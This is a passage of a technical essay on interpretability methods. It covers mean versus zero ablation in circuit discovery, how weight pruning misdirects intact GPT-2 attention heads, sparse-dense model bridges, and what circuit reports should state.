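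But amplification does not explain all compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines heads in GPT-2 that become more active when other heads are missing. With the normalisation denominators fixed, known backup heads kept about 81% of their increase and became easier to distinguish from other heads.

Freezing the normalisation factors can make a block appear unused when it is not. If a block affects the output only by making the stream larger, for example through an unread channel, the frozen factors preserve that effect after the block is removed. It is therefore best to test each block with the normalisation both frozen and free.

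### The case for mean ablation

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is not a complete test of faithfulness. They refer to a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. If a researcher describes two values of a node as having the same meaning, it must be possible to swap them. It must also be possible to replace a node outside the circuit with any value it takes on ordinary text. Mean ablation tests only one replacement value, and Gao and colleagues found it much easier to satisfy than the second requirement.

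They answer three objections to using it anyway:

- Averages can put the model in an unusual state. This matters only if the circuit depends on the nodes outside it, and an unusual state should harm performance much more often than help it.
- Averages can affect the results unpredictably. This adds noise, but it is more likely to make a circuit look too large than too small.
- Averages can remove variation that the model needs. To check this, they ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task became far worse, so the circuit was necessary.

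They also prefer mean ablation to exchanging activations between paired prompts, because an exchange can miss anything the two prompts share. In one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so exchanging activations would not detect the part of the circuit that copies the name.

The first two answers are convincing for random ablations. But pruning searches for combinations of ablations that keep the loss low, and 256 attempts per task give it many chances to find a rare combination that helps.

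Drori's results are inconclusive here because they come from zero ablation. Drori notes that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

Some evidence suggests that mean ablation has the same weakness. Zhang used it to find circuits that assigned images of one class to a different, unrelated class. These circuits used 19% of the dense model's nodes and reached 92.9% accuracy on new images, although the model itself does not classify images this way. To avoid finding such circuits, Zhang trained circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels.

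Circuits do not always pass the necessity test either. Yan and colleagues trained a sparse model of GPT-2's size and found that, on two of four tasks, ablating its circuits barely affected performance or even improved it. Perhaps other parts of the model could perform the same computation, or the method had selected the wrong nodes. This is weak evidence against the original circuits, because the model had only about 68% weight sparsity and no activation sparsity, and the method ranked nodes by gradients instead of training gates.

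A stronger test would ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to cause the most damage. A circuit that works only because certain errors cancel out would probably fail this test.

### Intact heads in a damaged stream

Pruning a model's weights can also change what the surviving components do. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) tested this on a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the correct next word after "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" is "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads, including "name movers", which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output.

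They removed whole attention heads or MLP neurons, without further training, and measured how much the name movers still contributed to the correct answer. The table gives four of the results. A negative contribution means the heads pushed the model towards the wrong name.

| Model | Accuracy | Name movers' contribution, relative to the original | Perplexity on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 100% | 11.5 |
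| 50% of heads removed by magnitude | 45.7% | 0% | 41.2 |
| 30% of heads removed at random | 36.4% | −9% | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons removed by magnitude | 17.7% | −31% | 74.6 |

Removing heads by magnitude eliminated the name movers, so they contribute exactly zero. A removed head attends uniformly, giving 6.7% of its attention to the correct name and 13.3% to the wrong one, which appears twice, as expected if it attended equally to 15 tokens.

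Removing neurons made the model choose the wrong name much more often than chance, even though all 26 of the circuit's heads were intact. One name mover now gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the correct one. It could still copy names, but the information it used to choose between them was damaged. Checking that all the circuit's heads were present would not have revealed this damage. Perplexity was also misleading, because the model that had lost random heads made fewer mistakes on this task despite having nearly twice the perplexity.

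Faumi and Sumanathilaka used only one random seed, so each result for random removal comes from one selection of heads or neurons. They also describe magnitude pruning inconsistently. In the methods section they say they removed the neurons with the smallest weights, but in the results section they attribute the failure to the loss of the largest neurons. If the methods section is correct, that explanation is wrong, though the measured reversal stands. The partial reversal after random removal of heads supports the more general explanation that damage to the stream can misdirect intact heads.

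Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test removing whole blocks, but removing a useful block after training would probably cause similar failures. Removing a block that was already bypassed during training is less of a concern, because later blocks learned to work without it.

### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Sparse models are too inefficient to replace dense ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before each block. Each bridge has an encoder f_i, which converts the dense model's stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder g_i, which does the reverse.

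Besides the usual language-modelling loss, training minimises three errors:

- the difference between each model's stream and the converted stream of the other
- the change in predictions when a run starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one
- the change in predictions when a run starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

Each mixed run switches models only once, because testing every combination of sparse and dense blocks would take too many runs.

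These losses compare the streams between blocks, not the blocks themselves. A bypassed sparse block can therefore sit opposite a working dense block without causing any error. Suppose a dense block doubles one channel from x to 2x, while the sparse block in the same position does nothing and its channel stays at x. Leaving out normalisation, the following bridges convert perfectly in both directions:

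| Position | Dense stream | Sparse stream | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | x | x | keeps the value | keeps the value |
| After the block | 2x | x | halves it | doubles it |

All three errors are zero for this channel, but the bridges do the doubling. The decoders are linear, so they can perform only simple changes like this one. If the dense block computed something new, the sparse model would have to compute it in another block, or the bridges would have an error. No one seems to have checked how often any of this happens in trained bridges.

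One possible check is to ablate a single sparse block and measure the bridge errors again. If the errors hardly change, the apparent match at that position does not depend on the sparse block. Reporting the size of the dense block's update at the same position would also help, since two inactive blocks would match trivially.

Gao and colleagues tested bridges on two pairs of four-layer models. In the first pair, they changed a sparse channel that represented the type of quotation mark and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In the second pair, they changed a channel that indicated whether a line of code should end with a colon, and the effect was weaker. Both results support the claim that the bridges translate what the residual stream represents at a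 given point, but they do not show that the sparse and dense blocks there calculate it in the same way.

Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow sets of text, for example to study deception or refusal in a larger model. Unused blocks may be more common in such models, because many blocks aren't needed to predict narrow text.

### What a circuit report should state

A circuit report should let readers distinguish blocks that the model does not use from blocks that the researchers left out. It should include the following:

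- The status of every block outside the circuit: structurally bypassed, functionally bypassed on general text, used by the model but not needed for the task, or untested.
- What replaced the omitted blocks. If they became constants, the report should say whether the circuit still works when those constants are zero.
- Any nodes that are constant within the circuit, and whether they respond to the input in the full model.
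- The number of nodes and edges, with edges that are not on a complete path counted separately.
- How the pruned model was normalised, and how much smaller its stream was.
- Every part removed or rescaled by hand, with the size of the circuit before and after and the cost of the change on general text.
- The results of ablating only the circuit, of pruning for a nonsense task, and of prompts on which different plausible rules give different answers.
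- The number of pruning runs, including those that failed, and how much the circuits differed.

The first item for the bracket-counting circuit would look like this. Anyone could complete the last row from the weights that OpenAI has published:

| Block | In the published drawing? | Status in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 attention | yes, rescaled | used |
| Layer 3 attention | no, removed by hand | used: its output to one channel is worth 0.004 nats per token |
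| Layer 4 attention | yes, rescaled | used |
| Layer 6 attention | no | probably used: part of the variable-tracking circuit |
| Layer 7 MLP | no, removed by hand | used in this task, but its overall effect is unclear |
| The other 11 blocks | no | no published test |
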